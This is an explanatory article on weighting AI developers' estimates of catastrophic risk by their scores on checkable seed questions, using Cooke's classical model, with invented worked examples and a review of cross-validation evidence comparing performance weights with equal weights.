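# Weighting AI developers' risk estimates by their record on checkable questions

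## What does it mean to weight a developer's risk estimate by its record?

Performance weighting combines several experts' probability estimates into one. Each expert first answers questions whose true answers the analyst can look up, and the better an expert does on those, the more that expert's estimate counts on the question that matters. The best-developed version is the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, which risk analysts have used in fields such as nuclear safety, volcanology and public health. One proposal for governing AI would treat the companies that develop it as the experts and, where they disagree about the risk of a catastrophe, give more weight to those with better records on checkable questions.

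Suppose three developers look at the same planned step, for instance the training of a far more capable system. Developer A puts the probability that the step ends in catastrophe at 1%, B at 5% and C at 30%. Someone has to decide before the step happens, and a rule that forbids steps above some level of risk needs a single number. The usual way to get one is the linear pool, a weighted average:

*p* = *w*A × 1% + *w*B × 5% + *w*C × 30%, with *w*A + *w*B + *w*C = 1

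With equal weights, the pooled estimate is 12%. If A has the best record and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 5.1%. Reversing those weights raises it to 19.6%. If the risk ceiling is between 5.1% and 19.6%, the choice of weights determines whether the step goes ahead. The highest estimate also has a large effect even when its weight is small. In the 5.1% result, C has a tenth of the weight but contributes 3 of the 5.1 percentage points.

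The three numbers are subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody can check them against a count of past AI catastrophes. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that there is little empirical evidence to base such numbers on, and that experts often rely on their best guesses.

A weather forecaster illustrates what a record could add. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use this analogy for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy) in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. If a forecaster's predictions of sun have been wrong one time in twenty, a listener who expects that pattern to hold can put 95% confidence in the next one. The 95% describes the forecasting process, and the listener gets it from the record without knowing any meteorology. An AI developer's estimate of catastrophe comes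 with no such figure. Barrett and colleagues add that outsiders find it hard to have confidence in a developer's argument when its probabilities rest on subjective judgment or on reasoning they cannot inspect.

### Scoring on questions that have answers

The classical model makes up for the missing record by asking experts two kinds of question, which Colson and Cooke (2018) describe in *Expert Elicitation*. Target questions are about the unknown quantities under study. Seed questions, also called calibration questions, are about items from the experts' own field with observed true values, and are used only to assess the person or company answering. For the three developers, the target question is the probability of catastrophe, and a seed question might be how the next generation of models will score on some test.

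A score for a developer's answers has to reward both calibration and informativeness. A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match what happens: about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance occurs, and about nine in ten true values fall inside their 90% ranges. But a calibrated forecast can be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. If two developers' ranges both contain the true value nine times in ten, the developer whose ranges are a tenth as wide has given more information. Cooke's model scores calibration and informativeness separately and multiplies the scores to get each expert's weight.

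A score also must not reward people for saying something other than what they think. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real beliefs. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 90% instead worsens the expected score to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Cooke designed his own score to have the same property over a long run of questions. This property ensures honest answers only from forecasters who care about nothing but their score, and a company with a product to release may care about other things.

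### Where the scoring of experts came from

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which exposed how widely experts could disagree about the same quantity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and an event tree works forwards from a first failure to its possible consequences. Both break a disaster that nobody has observed into smaller events, each with its own probability. Some of those probabilities had to come from experts. The study's leader, Norman Rasmussen, documented each step of the questioning so that other scientists could review it, and this documentation made the disagreements visible.

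When experts' estimates differ widely, a plain average gives the best-informed and worst-informed experts equal weight, and picking a favourite requires a reason. Cooke suggested finding that reason in data. In *Calibration and Information in Expert Resolution* (1988), he, Mendel and Thijs compared experienced and inexperienced people on questions from the experienced group's field and on almanac-style general-knowledge questions. The experienced people did much better on the questions from their field, but their almanac scores would not have predicted this, because the two groups did about equally well on general knowledge. Cooke concluded that seed questions must come from the experts' own subject, and he set out the full method in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). The result is also a warning for anyone who wants to score AI companies, because skill on one kind of question may not predict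 skill on another.

The case for scoring experts rests on how badly many of them do. Colson and Cooke reviewed the 33 applications of the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, the model's term for well calibrated, even though the studies had chosen them for their expertise. Overall, performance-weighted combinations of the experts' estimates were more statistically accurate and more informative than equally weighted ones. This is Cooke's assessment of a method he invented, and how well it holds up under stricter tests is a separate question. But the finding about individual experts is already a reason not to take three developers' numbers at face value.

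### How AI risk estimates come about now

People who estimate AI risk have borrowed much from nuclear safety, including structured ways of questioning experts. The most detailed protocol comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide a harmful scenario, such as an AI-assisted ransomware attack, into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each stage and the damage. They then ask experts how each quantity would change if an AI model could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

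The questioning follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group and revise them, and the analysts then combine the revised answers. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. This is close to the form of answer that Cooke's model scores. The experts also do simple calibration exercises, but only as practice for people who are not used to thinking in probabilities. To combine the answers, the analysts draw experts at random with equal chances, which amounts to weighting them equally. For simulated experts (a language model playing five different cybersecurity specialists), they take the arithmetic mean.

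Murray and colleagues did run one test with known answers. They falsified three of twelve probabilities before showing them to an expert reviewer, and he objected to all three. This was a good check that the reviewer was paying attention and knew the field, but it involved only one person, and spotting a planted error is easier than estimating a number nobody knows. They acknowledge the larger problem that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They hope to register predictions in advance for uplift studies, which measure how much an AI model's help improves people's performance on a task. Those predictions would work much like seed questions, but they would test the risk model as a whole.

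Agreement among experts is weak evidence of their accuracy. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), ranked human experts by "coherence to consensus", a rank correlation, and warned that this does not measure calibration against the truth, since every expert might be far off. Some of the answers were also odd. One expert seems to have overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave identical estimates for every benchmark task linked to a given risk factor, as though the difficulty of what the AI could do made no difference. Equal weighting by itself does not discount either expert's answers. Seed questions might have, if experts who are careless on the target questions are also careless on the seeds.

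The largest recent exercise used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk in their own area, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming current practices continue, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

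These figures are plain panel means. Saeri and colleagues selected experts by credentials, requiring at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions, and then weighted them equally. They say that the means summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that their panel members are "not forecasters with a track record of accurate predictions". They also cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than did superforecasters, people identified as unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Weighting the panel members differently could therefore change the 21.5% substantially. The study included no seed questions, so its data cannot show whether weighting by record would raise or lower the figure.

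*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) uses "recalibration" to mean a Delphi-style process that narrows extreme differences between assessors, without comparing their estimates to outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes a little closer to using a record. The institute asked AI experts, the general public and superforecasters for the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, so past accuracy at least helped to decide whom to ask.

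Jackson and colleagues reviewed the field after a workshop with 22 experts. They write that for estimates from language models, "calibration against ground truth remains a key unresolved challenge", and add that human expert groups diverge so much that the human baseline is uncertain too. Flood risk analysts can test their models against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Elsewhere, Jackson and colleagues note that weather forecasters combine several models and give more weight to those that have predicted better. They think AI risk analysis could do something similar with its models, but they do not extend the idea to the experts who supply the numbers.

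Cooke's method is known in this field. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of risk estimation by panels of language models, cites *Experts in Uncertainty* among its standard references. The closest work to weighting developers this way is *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which uses seed questions and Cooke's weights to combine the answers of several language models. Cooke's weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they were not best on every measure. They helped most where a model was good in one subject and unreliable in another, because the weights could differ by subject. But the experts in that study are the AI models, and the questions used to judge the result have known answers, as the seed questions do. As of October 2026, a search found no application of Cooke's method to AI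 developers' risk estimates.

So the proposal has not itself been tested, and whether it could work depends on two questions. The first is whether anyone can score the developers, which requires enough questions from their field, answers that arrive within months, and companies willing to say what they believe. The second, which looks harder, is whether a good score would mean that a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk is also reliable. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", and a seed question about AI progress is such a proxy.

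## How does Cooke's classical model turn answers into weights?

In the classical model, an expert first answers each seed question with three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. By the expert's estimate, the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the first number, an even chance of falling below the second (the median), and a 5% chance of exceeding the third. A developer predicting how the next generation of models will score on some test might answer 40, 55 and 75, which implies a 90% chance of a score between 40 and 75.

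The three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, then over many questions 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest bin, 45% between the low value and the median, 45% between the median and the high value, and 5% in the highest bin. Once the true values are known, the analyst counts how many fell in each bin. Those counts give the calibration score, and the widths of the bins give the information score. The model multiplies the two scores to set the expert's weight, but gives no weight to an expert whose calibration score is too low.

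### The calibration score

This invented example again has three developers, with 20 seed questions. If stated and observed frequencies matched exactly, the four bins would hold 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the 20 true values.

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | *T* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect agreement | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Developer A | 1 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
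| Developer B | 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 17.12 | 0.0007 |
| Developer C | 2 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 3.96 | 0.27 |

B's 95% quantiles were far too low. Six true values fell above them, whereas B's own probabilities implied one. Five true values fell outside C's ranges, two below and three above.

The column *T* measures the gap between observed and stated frequencies. In the standard statement of the model, by Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, the formula is

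*T* = 2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/0.05) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/0.45) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/0.45) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/0.05)]

Here *N* is the number of seeds, *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the shares of true values in the four bins, and ln is the natural logarithm. An empty bin adds nothing. The expression in brackets is the relative entropy of the observed frequencies with respect to the stated ones (also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence). It is zero when the two sets of frequencies are the same and grows as they move apart. A's observed shares are 0.05, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.10. Two of them match the stated frequencies exactly and drop out, which leaves

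*T* = 40 × [0.40 × ln(0.40/0.45) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05)] = 0.89

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will rarely get *T* = 0, because true values fall into bins partly by chance. The model therefore compares *T* with what chance alone would produce. If the expert's probabilities are right and there are many seeds, *T* approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. There are three and not four because the shares add up to one, so any three of them determine the fourth. The calibration score is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed:

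calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ *T*)

The calibration score is the p-value of a standard statistical test. A's score is 0.83, which means a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly in 83% of sets of 20 questions. B's score is about 0.0007, so a perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly as B in only about 0.07% of sets.

The model uses the p-value to measure how well the data support an expert's probabilities, and the exact p-value goes into the weight. This differs from a textbook test, which uses the p-value to decide whether to reject a hypothesis. Nane and Cooke (2024) emphasise in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* that experts are not being rejected as false hypotheses.

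That use is open to question when the scores are high. A perfectly calibrated expert's p-value is about equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so A's 0.83 and C's 0.27 are both ordinary results for such an expert. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives an example of two experts whose answers to ten questions are identical, except that one of them names four medians that turn out to be exactly right. The model counts an exact hit as falling below the median, so this expert's bins are lopsided and the score is 0.39, against the other's 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good calibration and not reading much into differences above it, but the model's weights depend on those differences.

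The number of seeds also limits what the score can show. With ten seeds, the best possible score is 0.83, because 5% of ten is half a question and no bin can hold half a true value. Twenty is the smallest number of seeds that allows a score of 1. The chi-square distribution is only a rough guide with so few seeds. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, cites a rule of thumb that every bin should have at least five expected observations, which analysts often relax to one. Ten seeds give each outer bin only half an expected observation, and he says they can reveal only gross differences between experts. The calculation also assumes that the seeds are independent, which studies rarely state or check, according to Calleo (2026) in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

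A developer can also score poorly by giving ranges that are too wide, because the true value should fall outside them one time in ten. If all 20 true values fall inside a developer's ranges, ten on each side of the median, its calibration score is only 0.24, slightly below the score of C, which missed five times. The score does not depend on how far off a miss was. A true value just above the 95% quantile goes into the same bin as one a hundred times larger.

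### The information score

To measure how narrow the ranges are, the analyst first fixes an overall range for each question. It is the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, extended by 10% at each end. Within it, the model turns an expert's three numbers into a full distribution by spreading the probability evenly inside each bin. The information score for the question is then

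*I* = 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₄)

where *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the shares of the overall range that the four bins take up. This is relative entropy again, now between the expert's distribution and a flat one. An expert whose bins take up 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the range has only restated the flat distribution and scores zero. Averaging *I* over all the seeds gives the expert's information score.

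Hanea and Nane work through some answers to a question about a percentage, where the overall range is 0 to 100. The answer 30, 50, 70 leaves 30% of the range in each outer bin and 20% in each inner one:

*I* = 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.20) = −0.18 + 0.73 = 0.55

The answer 40, 50, 60 is half as wide and scores just under 1.15. The answer 15, 17, 75 also scores just under 1.15, even though its outer quantiles are three times as far apart, because it puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. The score therefore reflects how concentrated the whole distribution is, not just the distance between the outer quantiles. Among 322 experts in studies from before 2006, information scores ranged from 0.25 to 3.81, and half were above 1.47.

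When answers to a question differ by a factor of more than about 10,000, analysts usually apply the same formula to the logarithms of the answers. Otherwise, on a scale from a thousand to a billion, almost any answer near the bottom would look extremely precise.

Two features of the information score matter for weighting companies. First, it depends on the rest of the panel, because one expert's extreme answer widens the overall range and makes everyone else look more precise. Second, the true value affects the score only by helping to set that range, so an expert can get a high information score just by putting the three numbers close together, whether or not they are near the true value.

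### Why calibration dominates the weight

Let A, B and C have information scores of 0.8, 1.6 and 1.2. B has the narrowest ranges and the worst calibration. Multiplying each calibration score by the matching information score gives about 0.66 for A, 0.001 for B and 0.32 for C. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives weights of 67%, 0.1% and 32%.

B gets almost nothing despite having twice A's information score, because the information score changes much more slowly than the calibration score. Information grows with the logarithm of precision, so halving the widths of both inner bins adds about 0.6 to the score, whatever it was before. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a supplement to a journal article on the model's results, contains the rule of thumb that doubling the information score means roughly halving the distance between the outer quantiles. This holds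 for scores that start near 0.6, but an expert who starts at 1.5 has to narrow the ranges much further to double the score.

The calibration score changes far more quickly. *T* is proportional to the number of seeds, and once *T* is large, the p-value falls roughly exponentially as it rises. If one of B's six high misses had fallen inside the range, above the median, B's score would have been 0.003 instead of 0.0007, more than four times as high. If B had shown the same pattern over ten seeds (0, 2, 5 and 3 in the bins), the score would have been 0.036, about fifty times B's actual score.

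To match A's weight, B would need an information score of nearly 1,000, and the highest among those 322 experts was 3.81. Cooke intended this. He writes that information scores within a panel typically vary by a factor of less than three while calibration scores vary over several orders of magnitude, so no amount of precision can make up for poor calibration. In the supplement's figures for 49 studies since 2006, the best and worst calibration scores within a study generally differed by a factor of 10,000 or more.

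The information score matters more when experts have similar calibration. A's calibration score is about three times C's, but C's ranges are narrower, so A's weight is only about twice C's.

### The cut-off

Because experts can choose their own information scores, they might gain weight by claiming more precision than they believe they have. The classical model deals with this by setting a cut-off, α, below which an expert's weight is zero:

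weight ∝ calibration score × information score, if the calibration score is at least α

weight = 0, if the calibration score is below α

In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, Cooke (2016) derives the cut-off from the requirement that the weight be a proper scoring rule in the long run. He proves that the weight meets this requirement by comparing the weights experts can expect from honest and dishonest answers as the number of seed questions grows.

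Honest experts expect true values to fall into the bins at the rates they stated. If they do, *T* follows the same chi-square distribution however many seeds there are, and the p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If p-values below α count as zero, the expected calibration score approaches (1 − α²)/2, or about 0.5 when α is 0.05.

Suppose an expert privately expects 10% of true values to fall in each outer bin but presents the ranges as 90% ranges. As seeds accumulate, the observed frequencies settle at 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, and their relative entropy settles at about 0.044. *T* is 2*N* times that number, so it grows without limit, and the p-value eventually drops below any cut-off. The expert then gets zero weight, however high their information score. Without a cut-off, the p-value would still shrink towards zero but remain positive, and in a panel where everyone is badly calibrated,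 a tiny score can be large compared with the others.

The proof holds only in the long run. In the example, the calibration score drops below 0.05 after about 90 seeds at those frequencies. Experts in the 49 studies that Nane and Cooke analyse answered between 7 and 21 seeds, and the proof does not rule out a small gain from shading 20 answers. It also assumes that the expert regards the seeds as independent.

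A Brier score has no such limitation, because it is proper for every question. Nane and Cooke still would not base weights on it, because a rule that rewards honesty does not necessarily reward quality. They imagine two forecasters who each issue 1,000 forecasts of rain, 100 at each of ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as stated in every group. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days in each group below 50% and on 99% of the days in each group above. The second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong, yet they earn a Brier score about half as large as the first forecaster's, and lower scores are better.

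The example is less one-sided than they suggest. The second forecaster separates wet days from dry ones almost perfectly, so those forecasts are better for deciding whether to take an umbrella. But someone who needs the probabilities themselves to be right, such as a regulator with a risk ceiling, has good reason to prefer the first.

### Choosing the cut-off

The proof requires a cut-off but does not say where to put it. The analyst chooses it by scoring the results. Each candidate cut-off leaves a different group of experts with positive weight, and their weighted distributions form a pool for every seed question:

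*F*pool(*x*) = Σ *w*ₑ *F*ₑ(*x*)

where *F*ₑ(*x*) is the probability that expert *e* gives to values up to *x*. The pool has its own 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, so the analyst can treat it as one more expert, count its bins and compute its calibration and information scores. The cut-off that gives the pool the highest product of the two wins. Cooke calls the resulting virtual expert the "decision maker", although it is only a distribution.

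With three developers, there are only three pools to compare: all of them, A with C, and A alone. A cut-off of 0.05 removes B and hardly changes the other weights. A cut-off of 0.5 also removes C, so A's answer becomes the group's answer. The bin counts alone don't show which pool would score best, because that depends on how the developers' distributions combine on each question. In practice, one expert often receives all the optimised weight. Cooke and Goossens report that this happened in 15 of 45 panels.

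Cooke and Goossens tried searching over all possible weights for the best-scoring pool on real data, and found that the resulting weights generally did not reflect how well the individual experts had done. Experts have less reason to answer carefully if they can lose influence to someone with a worse record. In one of their panels, on office rents in Dutch cities, combining the portfolio managers with calibration scores of 0.33 and 0.02 would have produced a better pool than using the best manager alone. But this would have given positive weight to the manager who scored 0.02 and none to a third who scored 0.15. The cut-off forbids that, so the best manager received all the weight.

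Even experts with zero weight affect the outcome, because their answers help set the overall range for each question. Hanea and Nane describe a study of melting ice sheets in which only two experts had positive weight. Removing one of the zero-weight experts from the panel lowered the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

The weights described so far are global weights, meaning an expert has the same weight on every question. The model can also use item weights, which replace the expert's average information score with their information score on the question at hand but keep the same calibration score. Experts who know little about a question can then lower their own weight on it by giving a wide range. This works only if experts are good at judging the limits of their knowledge. Cooke and Goossens say that practitioners use global weights unless item weights do markedly better. Item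 weights gave the pool a higher combined score in 41% of the 74 studies that Hanea and Nane re-ran.

Item weights would give developers an incentive to state overly narrow ranges on a target question about AI risk. These weights depend partly on how narrow a developer's range is on that question, and the true value won't be known in time to show that the range was too narrow. Global weights avoid this problem because they depend only on answers to the seed questions.

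### From seed questions to an estimate of catastrophe

In this example, the three developers give their probabilities of catastrophe as 0.2% (A), 10% (B) and 2% (C). The table shows these estimates pooled using the weights from the seed questions.

| Developer | Calibration × information | Weight | Estimate of catastrophe | Contribution to the pool (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 | 67% | 0.2% | 0.13 |
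| B | 0.001 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01 |
| C | 0.32 | 32% | 2% | 0.65 |
| Pool | | 100% | | 0.79 |

The pooled estimate is about 0.8%. With equal weights it would be 4.1%, so weighting by performance on the seed questions lowered it about fivefold. None of those questions was about catastrophe. They might have been about test scores, prices or release dates, and they affected the estimate only by changing how much weight each opinion received.

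If A and B swap their estimates and all their seed answers stay the same, the pooled estimate rises to about 7.4%. The seed answers therefore contain no information about whether the risk is high or low. The pooled estimate fell in the original example only because the developer with the worst record happened to give the highest estimate.

Removing B with a cut-off of 0.05 leaves the pooled estimate at about 0.8%. Removing C as well would lower it to A's 0.2%, a twentieth of the equal-weight figure. An analyst who followed Hanea and Nane's advice and treated A and C as equally well calibrated would give C more weight because its ranges are narrower, and would get about 1.3%. Each of these choices has some justification, but the resulting estimates differ more than sixfold.

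Anyone who already knows the three estimates can see which result each choice would produce. Cooke's remedy is for the parties to agree on the method before they know its result, which he and Goossens call rational consensus. Someone who later rejects the result has to show that the method violated a necessary condition of scientific procedure that nobody had mentioned before. The developers would have to accept the seeds, the scoring and the rule for the cut-off before anyone disclosed an estimate of catastrophe. Cooke and Goossens add that someone still has to judge whether performance on the seeds is relevant to the target.

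The example also combines two kinds of question that Hanea and Nane say an analyst should not mix. Experts answer the seeds with quantiles of a continuous quantity and the target with the probability of a single event. Cooke proposed a version for events, in which experts sort them into groups with stated probabilities of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. But it needs many more seeds, analysts have seldom used it, and the standard software does not include it.

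Turning the target into a quantity, such as the number of people AI systems will kill in the next ten years, would make the formats match but would lose most of the disagreement. A gives catastrophe a probability of 0.2% and C gives it 2%, so both would place it above their 95% quantile, and their difference would lie entirely in that tail. Experts don't specify how probability is distributed above that quantile. The model spreads the last 5% evenly up to the end of a range that depends on the other experts' answers and on the analyst's 10% extension. Nane and Cooke acknowledge that expert data provide little information about the tails of a distribution, which is one reason they want an information measure that is insensitive to the tails.

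## Does weighting by performance beat a plain average?

Performance weights have scored better than equal weights on the classical model's own measure in most studies that compared them, even on questions not used to set the weights. They score better mainly because they produce narrower distributions. On new questions their calibration has been somewhat worse than a plain average's, which is why researchers using much the same data have disagreed about which method is better.

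### Tests on the questions that set the weights

Cooke and Goossens published data from the first 45 panels, which included 521 experts. They compared performance weights with equal weights in-sample, meaning on the same seed questions used to set the performance weights. Performance weights did better, and still did as more panels were added. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues count 78 studies, and performance weights did better in 76 of them.

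Testing performance weights on the same questions used to set them overstates their advantage. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the best pool on those questions, and an expert who was lucky on them gets extra weight. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies that began after 2006. On the questions used to set the weights, the performance-weighted pool's combined score (calibration times information) was on average 3.36 times that of the equally weighted pool. On new questions, the advantage was less than half as large.

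Performance weighting can do worse than a plain average even on the questions used to set the weights. One of the 33 studies, about enrolling children in health insurance in Nebraska, had four experts and ten seed questions. Performance weighting gave all the weight to one expert, whose calibration score was only 0.03. The plain average of all four experts had a calibration score of 0.37. The average was half as informative, but its combined score was still about five times as high. Averaging experts who disagree widens the pooled distribution, so the true values fall inside its range more often.

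### Tests on questions held back

The best test would be to wait for the answers to the target questions, but these seldom become available. Researchers therefore use some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, which is called cross-validation.

Robert Clemen first did this with Cooke's data in 2008. He removed one seed, recalculated the weights from the others, used them to predict the missing answer, and repeated this for every seed. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he tested. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce nine or more wins about 21% of the time. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) report that Clemen found performance-weighted pools more informative but less well calibrated. Larger tests found the same pattern.

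Lin and Cheng applied Clemen's procedure to more of the panels. They found a significant advantage for performance weights with 28 panels, but no significant difference a year later with 40. Colson and Cooke are wary of both results. Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against the standard software, and some of their scores differ widely from those Cooke and Goossens published.

Cooke's main reply to Clemen was that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. He illustrated this with two experts who predict coin tosses. One gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, and each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave to the observed tosses. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the weights are equal and the pool gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by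 four to one. The pool's probability of heads rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the missing tail gets only 0.32. Whichever toss the analyst removes, weight moves towards the expert who did worse on it. Over ten tosses, the likelihood falls to about a hundredth of its value under equal weights, since (0.32/0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01.

The bias is real, but the example also shows a weakness in performance weighting. On a fresh toss of a fair coin, the pool that gives heads a probability of 0.68 assigns the actual outcome 0.68 half the time and 0.32 the other half, for a geometric average of 0.47, compared with 0.5 for equal weights. Weights that respond to a few chance results do lose some accuracy on new questions, but Clemen's procedure exaggerates the loss.

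Holding back a larger share of the seeds reduces this problem. Cooke took the 13 panels with at least 16 seeds, split each set of seeds in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. In 2014, Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split, which meant 1,022 splits for a study with ten seeds and 131,070 for one with 17. Across 62 studies this produced 75 million predictions, and in 74% of them the performance-weighted median was closer to the true value than the equally weighted median was.

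The 75 million predictions provide much less evidence than 75 million independent ones would, because the same experts and seeds recur in split after split. When each study is counted once, performance weights had the better combined score in 45 of 62. Those 62 were not fully independent, because Eggstaff and colleagues had divided the studies with the most seeds into parts that shared experts. After Colson and Cooke dropped those parts and the studies that also appeared in their own newer set, performance weights had the better score in 31 of the remaining 40.

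They then ran a corrected version of the same code on their 33 newer studies. For each study, they divided the performance-weighted pool's average combined score on the held-back seeds by the equally weighted pool's. A ratio above 1 means performance weighting did better.

| Share of seeds used to set the weights | Wins for performance weights, out of 33 | Average ratio of combined scores | Probability of at least as many wins by chance |
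|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 20 | 1.26 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 24 | 1.31 | 0.007 |
| 80% | 26 | 1.44 | 0.001 |

The number of wins is within the range of chance when the weights rest on only a few seeds, and the advantage becomes clear only when they rest on more than half. Colson and Cooke adopted the 80% split as their standard because it gives weights that are steadier and closer to those a real study would use. Averaging over splits of every size gives 23 wins, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 2% of the time. Their conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the 80% split, although the strength of the evidence does.

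The effect of performance weighting also varied widely between studies. At the 80% split, performance weights multiplied the combined score by 7.5 in a study of flight crew errors but more than halved it in a study of surgical procedures in San Diego.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights beat the plain average in 42 of them, and the average ratio was 1.63. The quality of the best expert mattered most. The ratio averaged 2.1 in studies where that expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 in the rest. Weighting may therefore bring little improvement for a panel of AI developers with no well-calibrated member.

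The weights can also be very unstable. One study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, so there were 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these versions. For seven of them, the weight ranged from none of the total to all of it, depending on which three questions the analyst left out. A regulator would have to rely on one specific set of weights, but Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method, not any specific set.

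### Narrower or better calibrated

In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, at the 80% split, the performance-weighted pools had about three-quarters of the equally weighted pools' calibration score and about twice their information score. Multiplying these ratios gives about 1.5, close to the average ratio in the table. Performance weighting therefore beat the plain average entirely because of its higher information score, despite its lower calibration score.

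Cooke's score multiplies calibration by information, but an analyst could reasonably value them differently. Squaring the calibration ratio to give it more importance still leaves performance weights slightly ahead, at 0.75² × 2 = 1.13, but cubing it puts them behind, at 0.84. Someone choosing between expensive options may accept a little overconfidence in exchange for a range half as wide, but a regulator who wants the truth to exceed the upper limit no more than one time in twenty has less reason to accept it.

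In the 49 studies, the average out-of-sample calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. How serious this loss of calibration is depends on how the scores are read. Cooke and colleagues call it a modest penalty, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster should average 0.5.

But a study with ten seeds leaves only two questions for the test, which is too few to learn much from. If both true values fall inside the pool's 90% range, the calibration score depends mostly on luck. It is 0.94 when the values are on opposite sides of the median and 0.36 when they are on the same side.

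The expected scores are also close together. With two independent questions, the model's formula gives a perfectly calibrated pool an average score of 0.56. A pool whose 90% range contains the truth only 70% of the time averages 0.40, assuming its misses are evenly split between high and low. Many studies had larger test sets, so these figures are only a rough guide to the published averages. Still, a pool that scores 0.43 could be substantially overconfident. The short test also favours pools whose ranges are too wide, because a pool whose range always contains the truth averages 0.65. This may explain some of the plain average's lead in calibration.

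A narrow range also doesn't help an analyst who wants a single probability. If a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, there is no range for better weights to narrow, so the more relevant evidence is how close the pooled central estimates came to the true values.

### Are the central estimates closer to the truth?

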